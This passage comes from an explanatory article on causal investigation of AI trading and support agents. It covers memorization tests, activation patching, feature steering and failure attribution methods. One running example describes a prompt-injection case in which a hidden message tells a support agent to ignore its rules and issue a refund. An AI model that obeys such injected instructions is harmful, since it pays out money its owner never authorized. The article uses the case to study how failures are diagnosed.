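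Editing the prompt cannot delete this knowledge, but an investigator can make it harder to use. In rta-bench-1's blind runs, code names replace the companies' names, dates become day numbers, and all prices start at 100. The software also masks well-known people and products in the headlines. Over 43 pairs, showing the real names and dates raised the return by 1.3 points on average. It also made the portfolio more sensitive to the market in 38 of them, mainly because the agents held more stock. The names therefore changed the agents' decisions, but they did not improve Luna's forecasts, even though Luna could recall the period.

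The gap between named and blind runs can reflect both memory and legitimate general knowledge, because a name also tells the model things like what the company sells or how risky its business is. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) therefore compares events before and after each model's cutoff. General knowledge should help in both periods, while memory of the outcome can help only before the cutoff.

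In the study, agents decided whether to bet on a share rising or falling relative to the market before each of 598 scheduled earnings announcements. Seeing the company's name had the largest effect on a multi-step agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. It raised the agent's alpha by 0.30 percentage points per announcement before the cutoff (0.17 to 0.46) and lowered it by 0.22 points after the cutoff (0 to 0.45). For the other three models tested on all the announcements, the name changed alpha by no more than 0.07 points in either period.

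Wang attributes Gemini's gain to memory, and that may well be right, but the name could instead have made the agent buy more often or in larger amounts. The announcements before Gemini's cutoff were all from 2020 and 2022, and those after it were all from 2026. Buying before every announcement earned 0.71% per announcement in 2020 and 0.04% in 2022, but lost 0.33% in 2026. Extra buying could therefore also explain why the name's effect changed from a gain to a loss.

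A more direct test gave Luna only the company's ticker symbol and the dates. Luna predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of the announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% of those after it. The first figure is well above chance, which is good evidence that Luna had information about these events that wasn't in the prompt. The drop of 5.9 points between the periods is less certain, because with 461 announcements before the cutoff and 137 after it, the interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +15 points.

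Over the whole sample, this test was right 57.9% of the time, while no agent that read the headlines, past prices and other data did better than 54.5%. If an agent bet successfully on one of the older announcements, an investigator could remove the headlines and prices without finding the cause, because the model might have memorized the outcome and needed only the name and date to produce it.

The pattern was different after bad news. When Wang had agents decide whether to buy after 409 sharp falls, company names improved their choice of stocks in six of eight comparisons. For the multi-step agents, that advantage did not consistently shrink after the cutoff, which fits better with the agents using general knowledge of the companies than with their remembering what happened next.

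Even with blinding, a model may recognise a famous crash from price movements alone. The safest test uses events after every model's cutoff, but these are scarce. The main earnings sample had only 75 such announcements, so a model would have had to predict more than 62.7% of them correctly to do significantly better than chance.

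## What can interventions inside the model show?

Replacing a headline and replaying the decision can show that the headline mattered, but not what the language model computed from it. Liu and Liu (2026) give an example of this limit in *Reading Is Not Using*. They added a paragraph about a specific risk, such as the cost of settling a lawsuit, to material from the annual reports of 12 American companies. They then asked Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model whose internals anyone can download and edit, whether to buy, hold or sell. In a document of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the paragraph raised the probability of selling by 3.2 percentage points compared with neutral paragraphs. When unrelated text lengthened the document to 128,000 tokens, the paragraph had no more effect than irrelevant text, although the model could still answer questions about it for all 12 companies.

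Several explanations fit this result. In a long document, the model may not recognize that the paragraph describes a risk, may recognize it but lose that information before the decision, or may retain the information but give it little weight. To tell these apart, researchers change the numbers inside the model as it runs. This method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output.

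### Copying one internal state

A language model processes a prompt in layers. After each layer, every token has an internal state, a list of a few thousand numbers that the next layer reads and updates. The model uses the last token's final state to score every word that could come next.

Activation patching replaces one of these states with the matching state from another run and checks whether the output changes. (Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list four other names for it, including causal tracing.) Suppose an agent has to answer "buy" or "sell", and we measure its preference as the score for "buy" minus the score for "sell". The test takes three runs:

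1. In the clean run, the headline reports that a regulator approves an airline's new route. The preference is +2.0, and we save every internal state.
2. In the altered run, "rejects" replaces "approves". The preference is −1.0.
3. In the patched run, we use the altered prompt again but replace one state, say the one at the word "route" after layer 12, with its saved value from the clean run. The preference is +1.1.

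The patching score is the share of the difference that returns:

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (1.1 − (−1.0)) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 2.1 / 3.0 = 0.7

Copying this one state therefore restores 70% of the preference for buying. Repeating the third run for other layers and words shows where the difference between "approves" and "rejects" affects the decision.

The result depends on how we measure the preference. If the model chooses only between the two words, it buys with probability 88% in the clean run, 27% in the altered run and 75% in the patched run. The score calculated from these probabilities is 0.79, but if we look only at which word is more likely, the patch restores the decision completely. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and the way researchers alter the prompt can both change the conclusions.

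Information passes from layer to layer, so several states along the same route can each score 0.7. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that the other 30% is stored elsewhere. The last token's state after the final layer always scores 1, because it already contains the answer.

We can also copy an altered state into the clean run to test whether the original state is necessary for the decision. As with changes to inputs, testing in only one direction can miss a joint cause or an overdetermined decision.

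### Patching financial prompts

*Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, 2024) introduced these methods to financial services. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), the Barclays analysts Tatsat and Shater tried patching on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. They used textbook statements such as "When interest rates rise, bond prices generally tend to", where "fall" is right and "rise" is wrong. They patched the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that carry information between tokens. A few heads in layers 8 and 10 pushed the model towards the right word, and some in layer 9 pushed it towards the wrong one.

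This is an illustration rather than evidence about financial agents. Tatsat and Shater print only one pair of prompts in full. The clean and altered versions differ only in the last word, "increase" or "decrease", which is also the word the model has to predict. The model's states before that word are therefore identical in both runs, so copying them from one run to the other could not change the prediction. Tatsat and Shater may have used other pairs in the test itself, but the heads they identified would still need to be checked on realistic decisions.

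Liu and Liu's experiment is much closer to an investment decision. Their model carries earlier text forward in two ways. Attention heads can look back at any earlier token, and other layers keep a running summary of fixed size, which they update with every token. Liu and Liu processed one document with the risk paragraph and one with a neutral paragraph, combined the stored text from one with the running summary from the other, and let the model finish reading. The rest of the document was the same in both. The table gives the average effect on the model's decision score, where higher values favour selling:

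| Text the model can look back at | Running summary | Effect on decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Risk | 0.191 |
| Neutral | Risk | 0.085 |
| Risk | Neutral | 0.067 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 0 |

Planting the risk in the running summary alone recreates 44% of its effect (0.085 / 0.191), even though the paragraph is absent from the text. Removing the risk from the summary alone eliminates 65% of the effect. By the formula for interactions between inputs, the interaction is 0.191 − 0.085 − 0.067 + 0 = +0.039, so the effects of the two routes are mostly additive.

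Any such operation disturbs the model a little. To measure this disturbance, Liu and Liu swapped running summaries between two neutral documents. The score moved by 0.046 on average, in no consistent direction. Removing the risk had a larger effect than this neutral swap for 11 of the 12 companies. The interaction of 0.039 is too small to distinguish from the disturbance.

They also tested the heads that attended most to the risk paragraph when the model made its decision. Blocking those heads' attention to the paragraph changed nothing, but blocking every head's attention to it removed 44% to 48% of the paragraph's effect. A chart of the model's attention would have highlighted heads that were not needed for the decision.

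The swaps show how the risk reaches the decision in 2,000-token documents, where it still has an effect. It is reasonable to infer that both routes weaken in long documents, because the most selective heads' attention to the paragraph fell to a few percent of its original strength, but the swaps did not test this. The draft is preliminary, and this experiment covers only one model family.

### Features are correlations until someone changes them

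Patching can locate a state that matters without showing what the state represents. Individual numbers in a state rarely have a clear meaning, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that rewrites the state x as a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the state from the list:

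z = ReLU(W₁x + b)
x′ = W₂z

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training chooses W₁, W₂ and b to minimise

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the state, and the second penalises using many entries. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) cautions that the list of features may be incomplete.

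A label such as "credit risk" therefore describes what activates a feature, not what the feature does. Suppose a "credit risk" feature is active for 90% of the applicants a lending agent refuses and 20% of those it approves. The text of an application could activate the feature and separately cause the refusal. The text would then be a confounder, and the feature would predict refusals without causing them. Similarly, *SAE-FiRE* (2025) uses features to predict earnings surprises from company calls, but this doesn't show that a language model relies on those features when it makes a decision.

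This problem occurs in practice in Liu and Liu's model. Its risk features were about 60 times as active on the risk paragraph as on neutral text in short documents, and about 30 times as active in long ones. Their activation on the risk paragraph did not fall with document length, which suggests that the model registers the risk even in the longest documents. But when Liu and Liu removed the main directions of these features from the paragraph's states at one layer, the decision changed no more than when they removed random directions. The features could still affect the decision, because later layers may have rebuilt the missing information, but their strong activation does not prove that they do.

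Together with the swaps, these measurements support the explanation that the model detects the risk but does not carry it through to its decision. Liu and Liu therefore had the model extract the key facts and placed them just before the question. At 128,000 tokens, this raised the paragraph's effect on the probability of selling from 0.4 to 8.5 percentage points, while repeating the paragraph word for word raised it only to 1.3. An investigator could have found this remedy by editing prompts alone. It may also overcorrect, since the paragraph's effect in a short document is only 3.2 points, and nobody knows how much the risk should count.

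### Steering financial judgements

Steering changes a feature's strength and lets the model continue from there:

new state = x + αd

where d is the feature's direction in the model's internal state and α sets how far to push it. A negative α suppresses the feature. The largest financial tests are by Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, who used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google. Its autoencoder has 131,072 features, of which they assigned 7,278 to 46 economic topics.

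In one test, the model classified about 2.1 million Reuters news alerts as good or bad for a company's shares. Chen and colleagues changed a feature associated with positive sentiment, and separately tried written instructions to be more or less optimistic. The strengths of the two methods aren't directly comparable:

| Strength | Positive after steering | Positive after instructions |
|---|---|---|
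| −100 | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| +100 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

Suppressing the feature made the model more selective in classifying news. A portfolio that bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news then had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 4.51, up from 4.24. The change in classifications, rather than the portfolio's performance, is good evidence that this feature can influence how the model judges news.

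In another test, the model chose between a fund of American shares and safer government bonds. Strengthening a feature for caution gradually moved its preference towards the bonds, while instructions to be more risk-averse caused sudden jumps. The instructions could also make the model choose a project worth $7 million over an equally risky one worth $12 million, which steering never did. Chen and colleagues conclude that steering isolates risk aversion better, because the instructions also changed features for other topics. Part of this advantage comes from their method, which steers one feature at a time and measures side effects with the same set of features.

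Tatsat and Shater steered a "credit risk" feature in the smaller Gemma-2B while it rated the sentiment of financial statements. With steering, the model correctly rated 953 "very positive" statements, up from 654, and wrongly called 36 neutral statements "somewhat positive", down from 132. They compare these results only with the unsteered model. Both improvements could occur if steering simply made "somewhat positive" a less likely answer, and steering an unrelated feature just as strongly would help to rule that out.

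Strengthening a feature may not explain the model's original decision, even in a well-controlled experiment. Gemma-2-9B-IT wrongly predicted that the interest rate on short-term American government debt would rise during the 2008 crisis. When Chen and colleagues strengthened a feature for quantitative easing, a policy in which central banks buy bonds, the model predicted a fall, in line with professional forecasters. This shows that the feature can change the forecast, but not that its weakness caused the mistake, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. To find a decision cause, an investigator has to suppress a feature that was active in that decision and see whether the decision changes.

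### From single features to a mechanism

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. Each arrow has a value that estimates how much one node contributes to the next. This value is usually the first node's activation multiplied by its effect on the second, with parts of the calculation held fixed. Researchers then remove the weakest arrows to make the graph readable.

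The graph is a hypothesis about the mechanism, and steering or patching can test it. Suppose an agent's preference for selling over holding is 2.0 after it reads that regulators are investigating a company. The graph attributes 1.4 of this to a "price will fall" feature, 0.4 to the direct effect of an "investigation" feature, and 0.2 to parts of the state that no feature describes. In the graph, "investigation" also acts indirectly, through "price will fall". If the graph is right, suppressing "price will fall" should lower the preference by about 1.4. If the preference falls by only 0.3, the graph omits a backup route or overstates the feature's direct effect.

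Chen and colleagues calculate something similar for the last step alone, by multiplying each feature's activation by the gradient of the forecast. When the model forecasts business investment, corporate-finance features account for 61% of the total size of these contributions. But this is feature attribution applied inside the model, and it only approximates the effect of removing a feature entirely.

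Causal abstraction starts from the other end, with a simple causal model that a person can understand. The investigator matches each of its variables to a part of the network, then checks that changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable. Suppose we think an agent first works out whether a holding is over its limit, and then sells if it is. We take a prompt with 500 shares and a limit of 1,200, where the agent holds, and copy in a state from a prompt with 1,000 shares and a limit of 800, where it sells. The result depends on what the state stores:

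| What the state stores | Comparison after copying | Predicted decision |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 1,000 against 1,200 | Hold |
| Limit | 500 against 800 | Hold |
| Whether the holding is over its limit | Over | Sell |

A sale supports our model, but a state that stores only the word "sell" would also produce a sale. We therefore need more prompts, including some that tell the agent to ask its owner when a holding is over the limit. We judge the explanation by the share of these tests it predicts correctly. Tatsat and Shater mention causal abstraction as a possible tool but don't test it. Neither Liu and Liu nor Chen and colleagues match a whole financial decision to a simple causal model in this way.

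### Closed models, backup routes and long runs

A firm usually can't apply these methods to a supplier's closed model. It could run the same prompts on an open model, but the findings may not transfer. In Liu and Liu's experiments, a version of the 9B model with further training became 3.0 to 5.1 points less likely to sell after reading the risk paragraph in documents of 8,000 tokens or more when the unrelated text came before the company's filing. When that text came after the filing, the risk paragraph made the model more likely to sell at the same lengths. If two versions of one model can differ this much, results from an open model are weak evidence about a competitor's closed one. A firm that needs internal evidence would do better to build its agent on an open model or have the supplier run the tests.

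Backup routes make negative results hard to interpret, as with the attention heads. Researchers can patch groups of parts and copy activations in both directions, but they can't try every group. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes an audit checklist under which reviewers look for redundant parts and try to reproduce results with other prompts and measures.

Positive results can also mislead, because a patched run combines states that no real prompt would produce together. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* reports tentative evidence that some ways of altering prompts push models into abnormal behaviour, and recommends replacing words with similar ones instead. Controls like the swap between neutral documents help measure how much the patching itself disturbs the model. Even with such controls, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*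 (2026) advises treating a patch as evidence of a causal contribution in one setup, not as a full account of how the model works.

The financial experiments also examine single judgements, often one word long, whereas an agent may call a model dozens of times in a run. Patching each state separately in a 5,000-token prompt would take 200,000 forward passes for a model with 40 layers. Input replays can narrow the search to a few sentences in one prompt. For the airline agent, the investigator could then patch the states at the risk tool's warning and trace how the model got from the warning to "sell".

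## Which step or which agent caused a run to fail?

Investigators have to find out which step of a run went wrong before they can study a single model call closely. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The money leaves at the third step, but a developer who examined only that step would find a correct call to a working tool, because the agent made the decision at the second step.

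### Reading the log

The easiest approach is to give a language model the log and ask where the run failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests this on Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which that agent made the decisive error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

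According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the collection contains 184 failed runs, all made with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and Magentic-One, which uses a fixed team. Newer models may read such logs better, but Zhang and colleagues think larger models and stronger reasoning won't be enough, because language models have trouble locating errors in long logs.

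Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state precisely what the methods are supposed to find. A step t is a decisive error if replacing its action with a feasible correct one, keeping everything before it and rerunning everything after it would turn the failure into a success. The root cause is the earliest such step:

t* = min { t : correcting step t makes the run succeed }

This is a counterfactual, but a language model that only reads the log never carries out the replacement.

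Jin and colleagues don't carry it out either, although their method has the best published results. Their program has a language model read the log and extracts the model's internal state at each step. It compares these states with the average state in successful runs, and a small network ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the root cause. They trained it on 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs. On four benchmarks, its top-ranked step matched the step labelled as the root cause more often than any rival method's. On Who&When, it led the best rival by 5.65 percentage points for the automatically assembled teams and 9.19 points for the fixed one. The network learns which internal states tend to accompany a label, so its ranking predicts the label and needs the same caution as any other correlation.

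Some benchmarks also accept answers that are close to the labelled step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a second accuracy figure that counts any answer within a set number of steps of the label as correct. This is reasonable if a developer will read the neighbouring steps anyway. But with a tolerance of one step, a method that always blamed the payment would be scored as correct on the refund.

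Letting the judge run code can help with the easier question of whether the agent or a defect in the task was at fault. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a language model that could run tests and inspect errors made this judgement. Its agreement with people was 0.833, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weaker models blamed the task too often and invented plausible defences of the agent.

### Redrawing one decision at a time

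Shah's program, Causal Agent Replay, reruns the agent instead of judging its log. It treats the run as a structural causal model and records it as

τ = [ s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y ]

Here aₖ is the agent's action at step k, such as a tool call, and oₖ is the tool's reply. The agent draws aₖ at random from π( · | sₖ), where π is the language model and sₖ is its input at that step, including its instructions, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages. The developer supplies a function that turns the finished run into an outcome y between 0 and 1. In the refund example, y could be 1 if the agent paid a customer who wasn't entitled to the refund.

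An investigator can intervene on this model in five ways:

| Intervention | What it changes | Example in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | Draws the action again from the same model and state | Let the agent decide again whether to refund |
| do_action | Forces a chosen action | Make the agent refuse |
| do_observation | Replaces a tool's reply | Change the order record |
| do_context | Edits the history the agent sees | Delete the hidden instruction |
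| do_policy | Switches to another model from this step on | Let a different model finish the run |

After any of these changes, the agent makes all its later decisions again. The program continues the run many times from the same point and reports the share of continuations that end badly, with a confidence interval. Replacing the risk tool's false warning in the airline agent's saved inputs was a do_observation intervention.

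To find the responsible step, Shah relies on do_resample, which leaves the agent's information alone and only repeats the choice. The program does this for each step in turn, keeping all earlier actions as they were. Suppose the agent gives in to the hidden instruction 60% of the time, and always carries out whatever it has decided:

| Step redrawn | Continuations that still end in a refund | Reduction |
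|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | 40 points |
| Decide on the refund | 60% | 40 points |
| Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

The harmless lookup seems to matter as much as the decision because redrawing it makes the agent decide again, and the new decision accounts for the whole reduction. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment. In the example, this is the decision, the last step where choosing again could have prevented the loss.

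The Who&When definition instead selects the earliest step, so it can give a different answer for the same run. The agent could have passed the suspicious message to a person at the lookup step, and if that counts as a feasible correction, the lookup becomes the root cause. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* describes the label as the earliest *incorrect* action that contributed to the failure. That would rule out the lookup, but someone would have to judge which actions were incorrect.

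Shah's rule depends on statistical significance and ignores effect size. Suppose the agent backs out 3% of the time when it is about to call the refund tool. With 20 continuations, the interval for that step would nearly always include zero and the rule would pick the decision, but with 1,000 the interval would exclude zero and the rule would pick the tool call. More computation would lead to a worse answer unless the investigator also required a minimum effect, such as 10 percentage points.

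Redrawing also tends to miss mistakes that an agent makes reliably. The airline agent sold in 90 of 100 unchanged reruns, so redrawing its choice would have prevented only about one sale in ten, while correcting the risk tool's reply prevented most of them. If the agent had sold every time it saw the warning, redrawing would have had no effect at any step, and the program would have found no responsible step. do_resample measures how far the outcome depended on chance in the agent's choices. To find out what made a bad choice likely, the investigator has to change what the agent saw, using do_observation or do_context.

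### Two errors that fail together

Testing steps one by one also gives confusing results when a failure needs two errors. Suppose a payment agent enters the wrong amount from an invoice and then fails to catch the mistake in a final check. The payment is wrong only if both steps fail. Shah tested the program on an artificial run with this structure and a third step that had no effect.

Shah gives the correct total effect as 1 − q² = 0.91, where q is the chance that a step goes wrong when the agent redraws it, so q is 0.3. Let v(S) be the chance of failure when the program holds the steps in S as they happened and redraws the others. With both steps redrawn, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With one held and the other redrawn it is 0.3, and with both held the failure is certain. The Shapley value of each step is

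φ = ½ (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ (1 − 0.30) = 0.105 + 0.35 = 0.455

The two values add up to 0.91, as they should. The program estimated them as 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step's value as roughly zero, for a total of 0.909.

Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so it lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step, with the first error in place, lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. These single-step effects add up to 1.61, well above the total of 0.91. The latest-step rule would select only the second step, the check, although both errors were equally necessary.

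The rule behaves differently if either error is enough for a failure, for example if the agent enters both the wrong amount and the wrong account number. With the same q, the chances of failure are:

| Steps held as they happened | Both errors needed | Either error enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| First only | 0.30 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.30 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, redrawing the second step changes nothing, because the first error is still there. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second and prevents the failure 49% of the time, so the rule now selects the first step. The Shapley values are again equal, at 0.245 each, and only the table shows whether correcting one step would have been enough. The program has to estimate these chances anyway, so it would be sensible to report them with the Shapley values.

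Holding a late step fixed while redrawing an early one can also produce a sequence of steps that makes no sense. In the refund run, the program would sometimes keep the call to the refund tool even though the agent had now decided to refuse the refund. The outcome of that combination is included in the average, like the output for an impossible loan applicant.

### Correcting a step instead of redrawing it

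A developer may care more about whether a better action would have saved the run than about what would have happened by chance. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) test this by having a language model propose three small corrections for each step of a failed run. The step's "causal responsibility score" is 1 if at least one correction leads to success, and 0 otherwise. The program keeps the successful correction that changes the fewest words.

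They tried this on school mathematics, programming, and two sets of questions that require web searches, one of them medical. The program repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. (The counts for programming can't all be right, since 523 successes and 488 failures exceed the stated total of 947.)

A score of 1 shows that somebody could have rescued the run at that step, which is weaker than showing that the step was at fault. In the refund example, if the three corrections to the harmless lookup only reword it, the agent still makes its decision afresh each time and refuses the refund 40% of the time. The chance that at least one attempt avoids the refund is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, so the lookup would usually score 1. Taking the best of several attempts worsens the problem Shah identified, because a single lucky continuation is enough to give the step a score of 1.

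The language model that proposed the corrections was also given the right answer, though it was instructed not to use it directly. Without the answer, results fell by 21 percentage points on the general search questions, where the full method had repaired only 21.9% of failures. Many of those repairs may therefore have depended on knowing the answer. Someone investigating a bad trade knows how the price moved afterwards, and could easily "correct" an early step with information the agent couldn't have had.

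For the search questions, the program used another language model to predict whether a corrected run would succeed, instead of rerunning the agent. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from the general set and 30 from the medical set by hand, and found that about 91% and 86%, respectively, were genuine. These rates are fairly good, but a predicted outcome is weaker evidence than actually rerunning the agent.

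On the programming tasks, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures, while a simpler method, in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole answer, repaired 80.3%. A run can therefore be easy to repair without anyone knowing what went wrong. But CausalFlow makes smaller corrections, so a developer can see more clearly what fixed the run.

AgenTracer, a method from 2025, uses corrections to produce training data. As Shah describes it, the method replaces an action with a known good one and replays the run. Jin and colleagues add that it also plants faults in successful runs, and that its developers used the resulting examples to train a language model with 8 billion parameters. When that model diagnoses a new failure, it reads the log and names a step with its reasons. Its training labels come from interventions, but the diagnosis itself does not. The four methods therefore answer different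 questions:

| Method | What it changes during diagnosis | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | Redraws the agent's own choice, or makes another chosen change | Change in the chance of failure |
| CausalFlow | Substitutes a proposed correction | Whether any correction rescued the run |
| AgenTracer | Nothing | A predicted step, with reasons |
| ReCast | Nothing | A ranking of the steps |

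### When several answers are right

All of these benchmarks and rules assume that one step is to blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several reasonable attributions, and introduces MP-Bench, in which experts label failures from more than one perspective. It also questions the labels in benchmarks built entirely by program, including the one made with AgenTracer, because multi-agent logs and the causes of failures are both complicated.

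In the refund example, the language model team could blame the decision to obey a stranger's instruction, the team handling incoming messages could blame the step that passed the instruction on, and the payments team could blame the lack of an approval limit. Each team could have prevented the loss. In the example of the wrong invoice amount, a benchmark that accepts only the first error would mark the missed check as a wrong answer, even though correcting either step would have prevented the incorrect payment.

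Some of the low accuracy on Who&When may therefore reflect disagreement about labels rather than bad diagnosis. Such disagreement is unlikely to explain all of the errors. Even if two or three steps in a long log could each be defended as the cause of failure, most steps would still be clearly wrong, and even the right agent was identified only about half the time.

Trading adds a difficulty because a failed run may contain no error at all. A wrong answer to a school mathematics problem implies a mistake somewhere, but a sensible investment in an airline can lose money because its engine supplier announces a fault the next day. If the investigator sets y to 1 whenever a trade loses money, the program will identify the decision to buy as responsible, because redrawing that decision prevents the loss whenever the agent happens not to buy. The decision did lead to the loss, but it may not need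 repair. To find errors, the investigator needs an outcome that the agent could have got right with the information it had, such as whether it stayed within the owner's limits.

### Credit within a team of trading agents

A trading system with several agents has to decide how much to trust each one. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (Pei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three specialist agents that trades 13 crypto assets. One specialist studies prices and charts, another studies activity on the cryptocurrencies' public ledgers ("on-chain" data), and the third studies economic data and public sentiment.

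Every day, each specialist proposes a portfolio, each pair debates and proposes another, and a fourth agent writes a seventh portfolio on behalf of all three. The system gives each of these seven a value based on its past returns, combining average return with the Sharpe ratio. It then uses Shapley values to divide the value of the three-agent portfolio among the specialists. The Sharpe ratios over the whole test show how this works:

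| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Market | 1.54 |
| On-chain | 1.18 |
| Macro | 0.83 |
| Market and on-chain | 1.34 |
| Market and macro | 1.10 |
| On-chain and macro | 0.98 |
| All three | 1.33 |

Using these ratios alone, the market specialist's credit is

⅓ (1.54) + ⅙ (1.34 − 1.18) + ⅙ (1.10 − 0.83) + ⅓ (1.33 − 0.98) = 0.70

The same calculation gives 0.46 to the on-chain specialist and 0.17 to the macro specialist. The three shares of the total are about 53%, 35% and 13%, close to the average weights of 50%, 35% and 15% that the system used after its first 100 days.

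The system adjusts the Shapley values before using them as weights. It sets negative values to zero and shifts gradually from equal weights to the Shapley shares over the first few months. It then raises the market specialist's weight in rising markets and the macro specialist's in falling ones. A specialist that has recently done much better than the others temporarily gets 80% of the weight. Finally, the system blends the seven portfolios and applies rules that limit risk.

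The credit also depends on the format of the debates. The market specialist did better alone than any pair or the full group, so the credit divides a total of 1.33, which is less than the specialist's own 1.54. Pei and colleagues suggest that the debates forced specialists with different data to compromise when their disagreement was useful. A low credit may therefore mean that a specialist had poor information, or that a debate diluted its good information.

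Pei and colleagues claim that the Shapley calculation makes each agent's reasoning "causally (not merely rhetorically) linked" to the portfolio. Part of this is true by construction, because the final portfolio is a weighted mixture of the agents' proposals. Changing a weight or a proposal changes the portfolio, and anyone can calculate by how much.

The claim doesn't hold for the reasoning, because the Shapley calculation uses only returns. Suppose a specialist proposes 40% Bitcoin and writes that public sentiment is improving. Replacing this explanation with an unrelated one, while keeping the 40%, would leave the specialist's credit unchanged. The explanation might have led the specialist to choose 40%, or influenced the debates, but an investigator can't tell either from credit based on returns. To test whether the reasoning affected the proposal, the investigator would have to edit the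 written reasoning, have the specialist propose a portfolio again and see whether the proposal changed.

The experiments don't include such a test. Pei and colleagues replayed five recorded runs with different weighting rules and risk limits, but reused the same proposals every time. Their full weighting method gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.512, compared with 1.374 for equal weights, and did better in all five runs. This is good evidence that the weighting method affected performance in these replays, before trading costs. But the Shapley values were only part of the method, and removing them lowered the ratio by 0.057, compared with 0.157 for removing the rule for how much cash to hold.

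When three simple rules that produce no reasoning replaced the language models, the weighting method still raised the Sharpe ratio, but by 0.065 instead of 0.137. This kind of credit can therefore be useful even when there is no reasoning to link to the portfolio.

Nor does the credit explain a loss on a particular day. It averages past returns with weights that fade slowly, and by the end of the test the latest day counts for about 0.4% of the average. A specialist with the highest credit can still be the main cause of today's loss. Suppose the weights are 50%, 35% and 15%, and today the market specialist's proposal loses 6%, the on-chain proposal gains 1% and the macro proposal loses 2%. Leaving aside the debates and risk rules, the portfolio changes by

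0.50 × (−6%) + 0.35 × 1% + 0.15 × (−2%) = −2.95%

Replacing the market specialist's proposal with cash would have turned this loss into a gain of 0.05%. That proposal therefore accounts for the whole loss, even though the specialist had a good record, which is why its weight was large.

Agents that exchange messages need a different test, because changing one message can alter what the other agents do. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes a method called C3, which holds the conversation fixed up to a certain point, samples other messages that one agent could have sent, and compares the team's resulting performance. Applied to the trading council, C3 would show whether the macro specialist's argument in a debate changed the pair's portfolio, which past returns alone can't show.

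### The cost of replaying a run

Replays need many model calls. Redrawing each step of a 20-step run 100 times takes 21,000 calls, because redrawing the first step reruns all 20 steps and redrawing the last reruns only one. Estimating Shapley values for the same run takes about 210,000 calls, with 50 random orders and 20 continuations for each set of held steps. Shah's program estimates every set afresh for each order, since reusing old estimates would hide the sampling error. A firm could run this many calls after a serious loss but hardly for every disputed refund, so a less demanding method that reads logs could first narrow the search to a few steps.

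Keeping a log suitable for replay can also change how the agent performs. Bonagiri and colleagues had their agents write each step in a fixed format and note which earlier steps it depended on. This lowered the success rate on the mathematics problems from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs brought it back to 88.1%, so they only offset the loss caused by the format.

Shah notes that a model on a supplier's servers can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice, because the arithmetic depends on which other requests the server is processing. The program therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded action. A model run on the firm's own computer, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, reproduced its actions exactly.

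Tools that move money are the hardest part to replay. Rerunning the refund agent with the real tool would pay the customer again, perhaps hundreds of times. Shah leaves such tools out and uses mock versions with reproducible replies. A recorded reply works only if the agent makes the same call again. If the agent originally refunded $90 and now asks to refund $40, the log contains no reply to that request, so the investigator has to simulate the payment system. Liu and Li point out that hidden state and changing outside services create the same problem, and that a text log isn't enough to restore them. For a trade, the simulation would also have to estimate how the market would have responded to a different order, and an error in that estimate could change which step the investigator blames for the loss.

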